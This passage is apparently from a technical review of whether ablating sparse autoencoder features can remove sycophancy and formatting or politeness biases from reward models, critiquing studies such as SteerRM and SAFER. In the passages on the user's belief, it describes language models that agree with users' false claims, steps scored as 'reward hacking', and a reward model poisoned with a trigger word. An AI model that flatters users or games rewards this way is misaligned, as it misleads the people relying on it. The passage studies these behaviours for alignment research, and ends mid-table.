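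Ablation could work better than expected if the SAE has a feature for correct agreement that has absorbed the general concept of agreement. The general agreement feature would then be active only on agreement with false claims, and ablating it would remove sycophancy without affecting correct answers. Whether an SAE learns this helpful arrangement or the harmful one depends on its training, and the developer can't choose between them.

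Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, worked out when merging related concepts saves an SAE money, so to speak. Take a family such as apple, banana and pear, with k members active at once. They share a "fruit" direction, and α is the size of what makes each one distinctive. If the SAE pays λ for every active feature, separate features cost λk and leave no error. One "fruit" feature costs λ and leaves an error of α²k. Merging is cheaper when

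λ ≥ α²k / (k − 1)

With three fruits active and α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.25 × 3/2 = 0.375. If only one fruit is active, merging never helps, because the SAE uses one feature either way. Agreement with a true claim and agreement with a false one should rarely be active on the same token, so by this formula the penalty does not favor merging them. This is mildly encouraging, but the formula assumes the SAE has room for every separate feature.

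Zhang and colleagues also call this merging "absorption", but they mean that a general feature replaces specific ones, while in *A is for Absorption* specific features take over from a general one. In artificial data, the formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 settings. They also tested Pythia-160M, where adding a family's shared direction to the activations made the category word more likely, and adding one member's direction had about the same effect. Editing a single member of a family may therefore change more than its label suggests.

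#### Different seeds, different features

A random seed determines the weights an SAE starts training from. If SAEs found the features that a model uses, the seed shouldn't matter much. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They counted a feature as shared if its closest match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means that two directions are identical. Only 30% of the features were shared for Llama 3 8B, and 42% for Pythia-160M. Even when they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in just one.

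Many of these unshared features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. A clear label therefore does not guarantee that another SAE would learn the same feature.

This matters for ablation. Suppose, for example, that the first number of an activation represents correctness, the second represents agreement, and a sycophantic answer has the activation (0, 1). One SAE learns the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Another learns (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8), which describe the same plane equally well.

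With the first SAE, ablating the agreement feature leaves (0, 0). With the second, the feature closest to agreement is (−0.6, 0.8), and it has a strength of 0.8. Ablating it leaves

(0, 1) − 0.8 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.48, 0.36)

The ablation has removed only part of the agreement and made the wrong answer look partly correct. With the toy reward's weights of 2 and 3, the wrong answer scores 2.04, still just above the 2 points for a correct answer that disagrees. Ablating both features would remove both agreement and correctness from any answer.

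Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found evidence that real SAEs vary in this way. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other SAEs, but most features were in either nearly all of them or almost none. The features that almost never reappeared still occupied much the same region of activation space from seed to seed, as if each SAE had divided that region differently.

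Their results suggest the problem is less serious for the features that matter most. Unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface details like word fragments and punctuation. Removing unstable features harmed the model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. If a sycophancy feature strongly affects a reward model's scores, it may well be stable. But this is a guess from averages, and the researchers measured effects on next-word predictions, not rewards.

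Stability also depends on the SAE's settings. Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained three TopK SAEs at each of three settings on Pythia-70M. They called a feature stable if it had a match in both of the other SAEs:

| Features allowed per token (K) | Features active often enough to study (%) | Stable features (%) |
|---|---|---|
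| 64 | 97.3 | 64.2 |
| 128 | 89.4 | 55.7 |
| 256 | 21.4 | 3.4 |

At K = 256, only 16% of the active features were stable, so inactive features don't fully explain the collapse. Even the better figures may overstate stability, because all the SAEs were trained on the same data in the same order.

A developer may be able to identify stable features without training many SAEs. Using six statistics from a single SAE, Lim and colleagues predicted stability with an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.61 using only how often a feature was active. The best single predictor was whether a feature had close neighbours in the same SAE. Isolated features were less stable, the opposite of what they had expected.

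### How much do newer designs help?

Several newer SAEs are designed to reduce splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka SAE orders its features in nested groups and requires the smaller groups to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages the first features to stay general. *Tree SAE* (2026) introduces a hierarchical design and reports that this design and Matryoshka SAEs both do much better than TopK SAEs on splitting and absorption. Another recent type, the MP-SAE, did worse than TopK on both.

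*C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct activations less accurately. Their general features miss fewer of the cases they should cover, but more of the model's activity is left in the reconstruction error, where ablating features can't remove it.

An ordinary SAE's penalty is calculated separately for each token, which is why absorption lowers it. Jin and colleagues' method adds a penalty that depends on how a feature behaves across a whole batch of examples. Suppose eleven answers contain agreement at strength 3, and one of them also contains a medical component at strength 4.

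| | Total strength (ordinary penalty) | Cost across the batch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement and medicine kept separate | 11 × 3 + 4 = 37 | √(11 × 3²) + 4 = 13.9 |
| Medical feature absorbs agreement | 10 × 3 + 5 = 35 | √(10 × 3²) + 5 = 14.5 |

The ordinary penalty favours absorption, so the method adds a second penalty that favours keeping the features separate. It applies this penalty mainly to features with similar directions, to avoid pushing unrelated concepts together. Jin and colleagues report less splitting and absorption with no loss of reconstruction accuracy. Their mathematical guarantee holds only when the general concept is common enough relative to the specific one, which was true of 88.1% of the 4,555 absorption pairs they checked.

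Researchers have mostly validated these designs on concepts like the first letter of a word, where they know the right answer for every token. First letters are a good test of absorption because a word's spelling never depends on the user. But an SAE that handles spelling well might still mix agreement with correctness, because agreement does depend on the user.

Gerasimov and colleagues have also made progress on seed dependence. They pooled the features from several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and built a new SAE from those most likely to reappear. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and did about as well on *SAEBench*. This would make an ablation easier to reproduce, but it could discard the feature a developer was looking for if false agreement is so rare that only a few of the original SAEs had learned it.

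## What happened when features were ablated in reward models?

Most of the evidence on finding and removing SAE features comes from ordinary language models. Researchers have also ablated features in reward models, but the cues they removed were mostly simpler than agreement with the user, such as bold text or a stock phrase at the end of an answer.

### Stock phrases in an early preference model

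In 2024, two researchers trained SAEs on six layers of a preference model with about seven billion parameters. The model was based on the open language model GPT-J and trained on HH-RLHF. They estimated each feature's effect on the score using integrated gradients with four steps on the 2,000 comparisons with the largest score gaps. They then ablated the 300 strongest features one at a time to measure their actual effects.

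Some of the preferences they found were crude. For example, adding "Thank you. No problem!" to the answer "France's capital is Paris" raised its score. Four features responded to parts of this phrase, and ablating them lowered the padded answer's score. In most versions of the test, though, it still scored higher than the plain answer.

The preference model also gave much higher scores to answers in which the assistant said it was wrong and the user was right. Ablating one feature for "I stand corrected" and two for "You're right" lowered these scores, but again not enough to explain the whole gap. The pattern was the same for questions about the author of *Huckleberry Finn*, the largest mammal and the number of planets.

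Researchers had already ablated a sycophantic cue in a reward model, but the features they ablated detected particular phrases. The test also didn't show whether those features helped the reward model when a user really had corrected a mistake. Other researchers asked at the time whether reading the highest-scoring answers would have revealed the same biases without an SAE. The reward model was also poor, and its training data may never have included "Thank you. No problem!" as a reply, so the experiment may mainly show how the model scored unfamiliar text.

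### Removing a preference for Markdown

SteerRM, published in March 2026, applies ablation to newer reward models. It targets Markdown, the symbols that chat assistants use to produce bold text, headings and lists. A reward model that strongly favors Markdown may score a wrong answer above a right one because the wrong answer looks tidier.

Sun and colleagues first had GPT-4.1 mini, an OpenAI language model, write answers in Markdown and then delete only the Markdown symbols. This gave them 500 pairs of answers with the same words and different formatting. For each SAE feature, they averaged its strength over each answer and subtracted the plain version's average from the Markdown version's. They wanted features with a difference that was both large and consistent from pair to pair, so they ranked them by

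score = μ / (σ² + ε)

Here μ is the average difference and σ² is its variance, both rescaled to between 0 and 1. ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose feature A has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.4, while feature B has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.1. Ignoring ε, A scores 2 and B scores 5, so B ranks higher even though it responds less strongly to formatting.

They set the ten highest-ranked features, out of about 1.3 million in layers 0–9, to zero. Unlike SHIFT, this procedure requires someone to name the unwanted cue in advance so that the pairs can be written. It also ranks features by how they respond to formatting, not by how they affect the reward, so some of the ten may have had no effect on it.

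The main test was RM-Bench, which measures how often a reward model scores a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answer has better formatting than the incorrect one in the Easy split, the same formatting in the Normal split, and worse formatting in the Hard split. The table shows accuracy before and after ablation for six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B, with their average in the last row.

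| Reward model | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 88.9 → 83.9 | 74.9 → 74.1 | 47.3 → 56.5 |
| QRM | 87.8 → 81.1 | 73.4 → 71.2 | 47.5 → 54.9 |
| URM | 83.9 → 78.3 | 73.7 → 73.0 | 53.7 → 61.0 |
| AllenAI, from the base model | 85.5 → 81.3 | 73.3 → 71.8 | 51.0 → 54.4 |
| AllenAI, from the instruct model | 90.7 → 87.1 | 75.8 → 75.1 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Tulu | 91.9 → 86.4 | 73.8 → 73.6 | 33.9 → 44.2 |
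| Average | 88.1 → 83.0 | 74.2 → 73.1 | 46.2 → 53.5 |

Accuracy on the Hard split rose by 7.3 points on average and accuracy on the Easy split fell by 5.1. We'd expect both changes if the reward models relied less on formatting, which had been helping them on the Easy split. The Normal split is the better measure of collateral damage because formatting can't help or hurt there. Accuracy on that split fell in all six models, but only by about one point on average. A seventh reward model, built on Google's Gemma 2, gained 5.7 points on the Hard split and lost 0.1 on the Normal split.

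Ablating the features reduced the average accuracy gap between the Easy and Hard splits from 41.9 points to 29.5, or by about 30%. Sun and colleagues say that suppressing the features eliminates differences due to formatting, but if it did, accuracy on the three splits would be about equal. Ablating more features brought the splits closer together on the Skywork model, and overall accuracy was highest with 30 features.

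The gains also depend on exactly which features the ranking picks. With 100 pairs instead of 500, six of the ten selected features were the same, but accuracy on Skywork's Hard split rose by only 1.4 points instead of 9.2.

The published comparisons use the original reward models as the baseline, not the autoencoder's reconstruction with no features ablated, and they include no test with randomly chosen features. Some of the accuracy changes could therefore come from the reconstruction rather than the ablation.

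The researchers also did not compare ablation with simply deleting the Markdown from both answers before scoring them. A developer who knows that Markdown is the problem can do this, and the researchers made their plain versions the same way. If the splits differ only in formatting, every comparison would then resemble the Normal split, where the six models averaged about 74% without ablation. Ablation raised their average over all three splits from 69.5% to 69.9%. Hua and colleagues found the same weakness in the biographies experiment.

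### Only the early layers

The features that respond most to formatting lie mainly in layers 1–3. One in layer 0 activates on a double asterisk in almost any context. A model can detect these surface cues from one or two tokens. To detect agreement, it has to compare an answer with what the user said earlier, which probably takes more layers.

SteerRM couldn't have edited those layers, because the SAEs' reconstructions became much worse beyond layer 9. The SAEs were trained on the original Llama-3.1-8B, and Sun and colleagues suggest that reward training had changed the later layers too much for them to work. But in their appendix, they report that the reconstruction error on the reward model closely matches the error on the original language model. If this is also true of the later layers, the SAEs fail there on both models, and reward training can't be the reason.

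Researchers can get around this limit by training an SAE on the reward model's own activations, as Shi and colleagues did at a layer three-quarters of the way through their model.

Even for formatting, the automated labels were unreliable. GPT-4o-mini described one selected feature as being about data structures and functions in programming, but its top passages show it activating on the symbols for bold and italic text. A judge who relied on the description might have kept this feature as relevant to questions about code. SteerRM avoids this problem by selecting features with matched pairs, so nobody has to judge the labels. Matched pairs are much harder to make for sycophancy, because changing whether an answer agrees with the user usually changes whether it is correct.

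### Is the SAE necessary?

To find out whether they needed an SAE, the researchers tried a method that works directly on the activations. For each layer they edited, they averaged the difference between the Markdown and plain activations and subtracted that average from every answer's activations:

x′ = x − d, where d = average(x_Markdown − x_plain)

Overall accuracy fell to between 47.6% and 59.5%, close to guessing. The researchers concluded that removing the bias requires first decomposing the activations with an SAE.

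That conclusion is too strong because the comparison method is poor. It subtracts the same vector from both answers' activations, whether or not the answers contain Markdown. If the rest of the reward model were linear, both scores would fall by the same amount and the ranking would never change. Any effect on the ranking must therefore come from nonlinear parts of the network, where the activations may be unlike those in training.

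The subtractions also accumulate. Each layer in these models adds its output to a running total that later layers use as input, so whatever the method removes in one layer is still missing in the next. If formatting shifts this total by one unit as measured at every layer, subtracting one unit at each of ten layers could remove up to ten units, although the shift is only one unit. Skywork's results look like this kind of overshoot. Its accuracy fell from 88.9% to 20.8% on the Easy split and rose from 47.3% to 81.5% on the Hard split, so it had switched to strongly preferring plain text.

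A fairer test would remove only as much of the direction as each activation contains. If v is the formatting direction, scaled to length 1, then

x′ = x − (x·v)v

Fein and colleagues reduced several simple biases by deleting single directions, although the method failed for agreement. SteerRM shows that ablating SAE features works better than subtracting a fixed vector, but an SAE may not be necessary for a cue as simple as formatting.

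### Moving the features to another reward model

All six reward models share the same base architecture, so the researchers could take the ten features they found in Skywork and ablate them in the other five. Accuracy on the Hard split rose in all five, which suggests that the models represent formatting in similar ways. Overall accuracy fell in four of them.

The worst result was on the Tulu model:

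| Features ablated in Tulu | Easy (%) | Normal (%) | Hard (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 73.8 | 33.9 | 66.5 |
| Ten features found on Tulu | 86.4 | 73.6 | 44.2 | 68.1 |
| Ten features found on Skywork | 54.2 | 63.4 | 62.3 | 60.0 |

With Skywork's features ablated, Tulu scored higher on the Hard split than on the Easy one, so it had begun to favour the answer with worse formatting. It also lost more than ten points on the Normal split. Sun and colleagues suggest that Tulu may use the same features to assess an answer's clarity or structure.

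The same ablation can therefore be nearly harmless in one reward model and damaging in another, even when the features have the same meaning in both. If someone found a sycophancy feature that was safe to ablate in one reward model, other developers would still have to test the ablation in their own models.

### The politeness test

The closest SteerRM comes to testing sycophancy is a small test of politeness. The researchers took 200 maths and code comparisons and had GPT-4.1 mini add phrases such as "glad to help" to the wrong answers. Skywork's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 61.0%. They then identified politeness features using new pairs of answers that differed only in politeness. After they ablated those features, accuracy was 66.0%.

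Accuracy appears to recover completely, but it was measured only on the altered comparisons. If ablation also changed accuracy on the original ones, it may have shifted the scores for some reason other than removing the effect of politeness. The changes were also small, with accuracy falling by nine comparisons and then rising by ten. And politeness doesn't depend on whether the user is right, so the test doesn't address the main difficulty with sycophancy.

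### Suppressing features that reverse a preference

The cues in *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, from May 2026, are changes that should not affect which answer is better. The researchers took comparisons that a reward model had judged correctly and altered them until its preference reversed. Sometimes they had GPT-4o reword the parts of each answer that most influenced the score. In other cases they added a warning to the better answer and an endorsement such as "This response is helpful and safe for general users" to the worse one.

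The comparisons came from Anthropic HH (also known as HH-RLHF) and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that people often answer with a misconception. Rewording reversed 41% of the Anthropic HH comparisons that a Skywork model built on Llama had judged correctly. Warnings and endorsements reversed 36%. On TruthfulQA, the same model ranked the true answer first only 28.4% of the time before any changes. The experiment left out the comparisons the model had got wrong, so it doesn't test whether ablation can fix them.

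#### Detecting the altered answers

The researchers trained an SAE with 16,384 features on layer 12 of each reward model. They then trained a small classifier to tell altered comparisons from original ones, using the difference between the two answers' average feature strengths. On reworded Anthropic HH comparisons, it was 94.6% accurate for the Llama model. A similar classifier using raw activations was 50.9% accurate, no better than guessing. When Claude did the rewording instead of GPT-4o, the accuracies were 72.5% and 53.5%.

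This is a large advantage for the SAE, but it may have less to do with interpretable features than it seems. The classifiers averaged over all the tokens in an answer, and the SAE had already applied a nonlinear step to each token. Suppose one number in the activation is +3 on one token and −3 on another. The raw average is 0, the same as if it had been 0 on both. ReLU turns −3 into 0 before averaging, so the average is 1.5. None of the alternatives tested applied a nonlinear step to each token before averaging, so we can't tell how much of the advantage comes from that step.

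#### Suppression and a learned correction

They first tried to reverse the changes by suppressing the 200 features whose average strength rose most when they altered the answers. They multiplied each feature's strength by −0.001. This is almost the same as ablation, and it drops the reconstruction error.

They also trained a learned correction, which adds a number to the original score:

r_new = r + c, where c = w·LayerNorm(z) + b

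Here z holds the answer's average feature strengths, LayerNorm rescales them, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. Training rewards the correction for ranking the better answer first in altered comparisons and penalises it for changing scores in the original ones.

The next table compares the two methods. "Kept" is the share of original comparisons that the reward model still got right, and "restored" is the share of reversed comparisons that it got right again. Before either method, "kept" was 100% and "restored" was 0% by construction. "RB2" is accuracy on RewardBench2, which was 87.0% for Llama and 83.0% for Qwen, a Skywork reward model built on an Alibaba language model.

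| Reward model, data and change | Suppression: kept | Suppression: restored | Suppression: RB2 | Correction: kept | Correction: restored | Correction: RB2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Anthropic HH, rewording | 85.8 | 29.5 | 81.4 | 93.8 | 20.5 | 87.1 |
| Llama, Anthropic HH, endorsement | 83.9 | 25.2 | 81.3 | 96.1 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| Llama, TruthfulQA, rewording | 89.7 | 36.2 | 80.8 | 100.0 | 51.7 | 87.5 |
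| Llama, TruthfulQA, endorsement | 85.9 | 17.9 | 80.4 | 98.7 | 92.3 | 87.5 |
| Qwen, Anthropic HH, rewording | 76.8 | 44.0 | 59.6 | 93.5 | 33.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen, Anthropic HH, endorsement | 74.8 | 60.5 | 57.9 | 93.9 | 95.2 | 82.6 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA, rewording | 78.0 | 49.2 | 59.8 | 100.0 | 59.3 | 84.3 |
| Qwen, TruthfulQA, endorsement | 77.3 | 65.2 | 58.3 | 100.0 | 92.4 | 83.9 |

Suppressing the features restored 18% to 65% of the reversed preferences but undid 10% to 25% of the original ones. Any disturbance to the scores would have produced some of that recovery. The researchers stopped rewording as soon as the preference changed, so many of the reversed comparisons must have been close.

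A test on another reward model supports this explanation. Suppressing the selected features restored 35.4% of the preferences reversed by rewording, about the same as suppressing 200 random features (34.8%). The choice of features mattered more for endorsements, where selected features restored 50.4% and random ones 27.0%. It mattered most in a reward model poisoned with a trigger word, where selected features restored 95.1% and random ones 14.1%. Feature selection seems to work best when the cue is a particular word or phrase.

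#### Collateral damage on other tasks

The larger problem is that suppression lowered Qwen's accuracy on RewardBench2 from 83.0% to between 57.9% and 59.8%. Suppressing the features for endorsements on Anthropic HH reduced accuracy from 73.2% to 32.2% on maths and from 76.6% to 54.7% on factual questions, but accuracy on safety stayed at 92%. A developer who tested only safety would have missed that the reward model had become worse at recognising correct answers.

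The damage may have come from the SAE's reconstruction rather than the ablated features. The researchers selected features separately for each dataset and each kind of change, yet all four versions damaged Qwen by about the same amount, and all four certainly shared the SAE's reconstruction. The researchers trained the SAE only on Anthropic HH conversations, so it may have reconstructed discussions of harmful requests well and mathematical reasoning badly. They don't report RewardBench2 accuracy with the unablated reconstruction, which would show how much of the damage the reconstruction caused. Keeping the reconstruction error, as Marks and colleagues did in SHIFT, might have avoided most of the damage.

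Two older reward models lost almost nothing, but they had scored only 27.8% and 41.8% to begin with.

#### Why the learned correction is not ablation

The learned correction did much better overall, and Qwen's accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed between 82.6% and 84.3%. Unlike ablation, however, it leaves the reward model's activations and original score unchanged. The SAE features serve only as inputs to a second, much smaller reward model, whose score the researchers add to the original.

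Suppose a reward model gives 3 points to any answer with an endorsement. The correction can learn to subtract 3 points when the endorsement features are active, which gives the same score as ablating them. But it can also learn to add 2 points for a feature of correct answers that the original reward model didn't use. That would improve accuracy without reducing the original model's dependence on endorsements. Something like this may have happened with Beaver-7B, one of the older reward models. A correction trained on TruthfulQA raised its RewardBench2 accuracy from 27.8% to as much as 36.2%, which is hard to explain as the removal of an unwanted cue.

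The correction also needs labelled examples in which the cue points to the wrong answer. For sycophancy, these would be comparisons in which the user is mistaken, labelled by someone who knows that. SHIFT was designed to work without such labels. When a developer has them, a learned correction may be more practical, though it can work less well on phrases it wasn't trained on. Corrections trained on one set of warnings and endorsements restored 81.3% of the preferences that those phrases had reversed in the Llama model, but only 68.7% of those reversed by new phrases.

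### Other uses of SAE features in reward models

Several other methods use SAEs to change a reward model's weights, its training data or how it calculates scores. They provide some evidence about whether features can separate one concept from another, but none of them tests ablating sycophancy.

#### Editing a feature's weight

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, build an SAE into a new reward model called SARM. They discard the second half of a language model's layers, pass the last token's activation through an SAE encoder, and calculate the reward as a weighted sum of the feature strengths:

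r = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Ablating a feature in this design means setting wᵢ to zero, which removes wᵢzᵢ from the score and changes nothing else. The score has no reconstruction error because there is no decoder, and no later layers could recover the feature from what remains. Of these reward models, SARM would be the easiest to use for testing whether sycophancy can be removed.

So far, Zhang and colleagues have tested reweighting a safety feature. They chose the feature most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores for the preferred answers to safety questions rose, while all other scores stayed about the same. They measured the distribution of scores, which doesn't show how often the reward model then ranked the better answer first.

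The design didn't seem to reduce accuracy. The largest version, with 4.3 billion parameters, scored 73.6% on RewardBench2 before any weight editing, compared with 71.8% for a larger Skywork model. Its features still have the usual problem that a label may not cover everything that activates them. GPT-4o labelled one feature "ethical considerations", but the passages that activate it include the stock closing "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." Raising that feature's weight might therefore reward pleasantries as well as ethics.

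#### Editing the training data

In SAFER, Shi and colleagues use features to decide which comparisons to change before they train a new reward model. They look for features that are more active in either the preferred or the rejected answers, and keep 32 that GPT-4o rated as highly relevant to safety. They then measure how strongly each answer activates the safe features relative to the unsafe ones, and score each comparison by how much higher this measure is for the preferred answer than for the rejected one.

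To test the scores, they reversed the labels of the 5% of comparisons that scored highest. The new reward model's accuracy on safety questions fell from 92.3% to 71.8%, while its accuracy on ordinary chat rose slightly, from 89.4% to 91.3%. Reversing 5% at random had little effect on safety accuracy. When they instead chose comparisons by the reward model's own score gaps, accuracy fell to 77.7% on safety and 57.5% on chat, so choosing by features targeted safety much more precisely.

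Removing bad data helped less. Discarding the 4% of comparisons with the lowest scores raised safety accuracy from 92.3% to 94.2% on the smaller of two models and from 94.9% to 96.5% on the larger. Discarding more did not improve accuracy further.

The same approach might find comparisons in which annotators rewarded agreement with a false claim, if an SAE has a feature for this. Researchers would need to choose the features carefully. SAFER's top-ranked feature, which GPT-4o described as harmful or discriminatory content, was more active in the preferred answers than in the rejected ones. Perhaps it activates when a refusal mentions the harm it avoids. Ablating it as a feature for harmful content could have made the reward model less safe.

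#### Training a new head on selected directions

*SparseRM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) leaves the language model unchanged. It finds the 128 SAE features that are active more often on good answers than on bad ones, and the 128 that are active more often on bad answers. It then measures how strongly an answer's activation points in the direction of each of these 256 features, and trains a small network to turn the measurements into a score.

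Built on Gemma-2-9B, this reward model was more accurate on TruthfulQA than four others trained on the same data, although it had 0.13 million trainable parameters and the others had at least 39 million. This suggests that Gemma's activations already contain much of the information needed to separate true answers from common misconceptions. But Liu and colleagues chose the features by how well they separate good answers from bad ones, so the same method would select features that track agreement in any dataset where agreeing answers are usually the good ones.

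#### Averaging over a feature

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. In *Causal Reward Adjustment*, Song, Song and colleagues (2025) describe one that gave a score of 0.973 to a step requiring x to be at least 5 and at most −5, which is impossible. They trained SAEs on the reward model and labelled steps that were wrong but scored highly as "reward hacking". They looked for features whose strength differed between these steps and normal ones.

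Instead of ablating such a feature, they calculate the score with the feature on and with it off, and take the average:

r_adjusted = 0.5 × r(feature on) + 0.5 × r(feature off)

Suppose a step scores 0.9 with the feature on and 0.3 with it off. Ablation gives 0.3, and averaging the two scores gives 0.6. If the feature adds a fixed bonus to the score, both methods produce the same ranking, because ablation removes the bonus from every step and averaging gives every step half of it. The rankings can differ only when the feature's effect depends on what else is in the step.

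Song and colleagues report that this improved final answers on two sets of maths problems, GSM8K and MATH, and that intervening on random features had little effect. Their argument depends on the features being unrelated to correctness. But reward-hacking steps are wrong by definition, so a feature that is more active on them could be responding to the error itself. In that case, averaging over the feature would remove information that the reward model needs.

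### Work aimed at sycophancy itself

None of these studies ablates an SAE feature for agreement in a reward model and then measures accuracy separately for users who are right and users who are wrong. The 2024 experiment looked only at the scores. Fein and colleagues measured agreement with both kinds of user but didn't use an SAE.

Papadatos and Freedman (2024) also targeted sycophancy in a reward model without an SAE. They used a linear probe to detect it and penalised the reward accordingly. In its simplest form, such a penalty is

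r_new = r − λp

Here p is the probe's estimate that the answer is sycophantic, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Like the learned correction, the penalty changes only the final score, not the activations.

The toy reward from earlier, which gives 2 points for a correct answer and 3 for an agreeing one, shows why the probe's training examples matter so much. Suppose the probe has learned to detect only agreement, so p = 1 for every agreeing answer and p = 0 for all others. The third and fourth columns show the scores with a smaller and a larger penalty. The last column uses the larger penalty with a probe that detects only agreement with false claims.

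| User | Answer | Agreement probe, λ = 3 | Agreement probe, λ = 6 | False-agreement probe, λ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Agrees, wrong | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Wrong | Disagrees, correct | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Agrees, correct | 2 | −1 | 5 |
| Right | Disagrees, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With λ = 3, the penalty exactly cancels the bonus for agreement, and the correct answer wins by 2 points in both situations. With λ = 6, the reward model scores contradiction above agreement even when the user is right. Setting a feature to zero can't overshoot this way if the feature only adds a bonus for agreement. With the false-agreement probe, even the larger penalty does no harm, but that probe has to distinguish true claims from false ones, and training it requires knowing which are which.

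## Does steering language models away from sycophancy keep them accurate?

Many experiments on removing sycophancy change a language model instead of a reward model. They are indirect evidence about reward models, because a small change to a language model's activations at the start of an answer can alter everything it writes afterwards. For example, a language model that has just written "You're right, I apologise" is likely to continue with the user's wrong answer. A reward model reads the finished apology and answer together and gives them a single score.

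If steering makes a language model agree less, the model may stop confirming true statements. In a reward model, however, a correct answer that agrees with the user can lose points without harm as long as it still scores higher than the needless correction, as in the toy example.

A reward model may inherit features for agreement from the language model it is built on. In either kind of model, an intervention should reduce agreement with users who are wrong without making the model reject users' correct claims. Researchers often test only whether agreement with wrong users falls.

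### Do sycophancy and truth have separate directions?

Vennemeyer and colleagues used arithmetic problems and simple facts to look for separate directions in Qwen3-30B-Instruct, an Alibaba language model. They calculated one direction for agreement with false claims and another for agreement with true ones, using their method of subtracting averages to compare examples of each behaviour with all the other examples.

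In layers 2–10, the two directions were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. Activations in the early layers mainly distinguished agreement from disagreement, not true claims from false ones. By layer 25 the similarity had dropped to about 0.07, so the directions were nearly at right angles. They moved somewhat closer again after layer 30. Four other models, including Llama-3.3-70B, showed the same pattern.

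Vennemeyer and colleagues concluded that agreement with false claims and agreement with true ones are distinct behaviours inside the model. But a model could produce this pattern just by representing agreement and correctness, with nothing specific to sycophancy. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for agreement, which is 1 or −1, and one for correctness, which is k or −k. A larger k means the layer represents correctness more strongly. If the four combinations are equally common, the same calculation gives

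- direction for agreement with false claims: (1, −k)
- direction for agreement with true claims: (1, k)
- cosine similarity: (1 − k²) / (1 + k²)

The similarity is 0.99 at k = 0.07 and 0.07 at k = 0.93. So the early layers may represent only whether the answer agrees with the user, while the later layers may also represent whether it is correct.

This affects what a developer should remove. When the user is wrong, the two possible answers are at (1, −k) and (−1, k), so they differ only along the direction for agreement with false claims. Deleting that whole direction from a reward model would make the two answers identical, whereas deleting only the agreement coordinate would leave them at −k and k, so the reward model could still prefer the correct one.

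Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They studied cases in which a model answers correctly, the user says "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the model switches to a wrong answer. They trained probes to detect this in the attention heads of Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, and compared the probes' directions with truthfulness directions found by an earlier method. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information between tokens.

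The two directions had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. Unrelated directions would have a similarity near zero, so these are somewhat related, but deleting one would remove only about 5% of the other's squared length. About a third of the 32 most informative heads were the same for both. Steering the model towards truthfulness made its first and second answers more accurate, but the model gave in to the user's doubts just as often.

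This is encouraging for ablation because it suggests that sycophancy and truthfulness overlap only a little. However, the truthfulness directions came from single questions and the sycophancy directions came from conversations in which a user objected, so part of the difference may come from the format.

### When does the user's belief take effect?

If the user's belief keeps a model from working out the right answer, removing sycophancy at a late layer may not recover that answer. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *When Truth Is Overridden*, using seven language models with roughly seven billion parameters each. They used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 academic subjects, and had a user state a belief in one of the wrong options. They didn't test users who were right.

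On average, the models chose the user's option 63.7% of the time. This figure includes questions a model couldn't have answered alone, where following the user is less clearly a fault. But the models didn't seem to be using the user's belief as evidence. Whether users claimed to be beginners or experts changed a model's rate of agreement by at most 4.4 percentage points. "I believe" produced 13.6 points more agreement on average than "they believe", even when the claimed expertise was the same.

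To find out when the belief takes effect, Wang and colleagues applied the model's final output layer to the activations from each earlier layer. This shows which answer the model would favour if it stopped there. They put the scores for the four options on a common scale:

DS(x) = (score of x − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

Scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so raw scores of 1, 2, 3 and 5 become 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. In the first ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the correct answer nor the user's answer scored clearly higher. When the user had stated no belief, the correct answer moved ahead at around layers 16–19. When the user had stated a belief, the user's answer moved ahead instead, and the correct answer never built up a strong lead.

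If a reward model worked this way, ablating agreement in a late layer might leave no preference for the correct answer in its place. There are two reasons to be less pessimistic. A probe may find information that the output layer doesn't use, and these activations preceded the model's answer, whereas a reward model can read the finished answer. Using activations from after the answer, Vennemeyer and colleagues could easily separate agreement with true claims from agreement with false ones.

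Wang and colleagues also tried to show that the late layers cause sycophancy. They took the activation from a run without the user's belief and inserted it into a run with the belief, which reduced Llama's sycophancy by 36%. But they did this at layer 32, the model's last layer, so the swap replaced almost everything the model had computed about its answer and can't isolate what is specific to sycophancy.

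### Do facts and opinions share a direction?

Baez and colleagues compared factual and opinion sycophancy in two language models. In each conversation, the model corrected a false claim or declined to take a side, and then the user pushed back. They trained each probe on one kind of conversation to detect when the model gave in, then tested it on both kinds. This table gives each probe's AUC; random guessing would score 0.5.

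| Language model | Probe trained on | AUC on facts | AUC on opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
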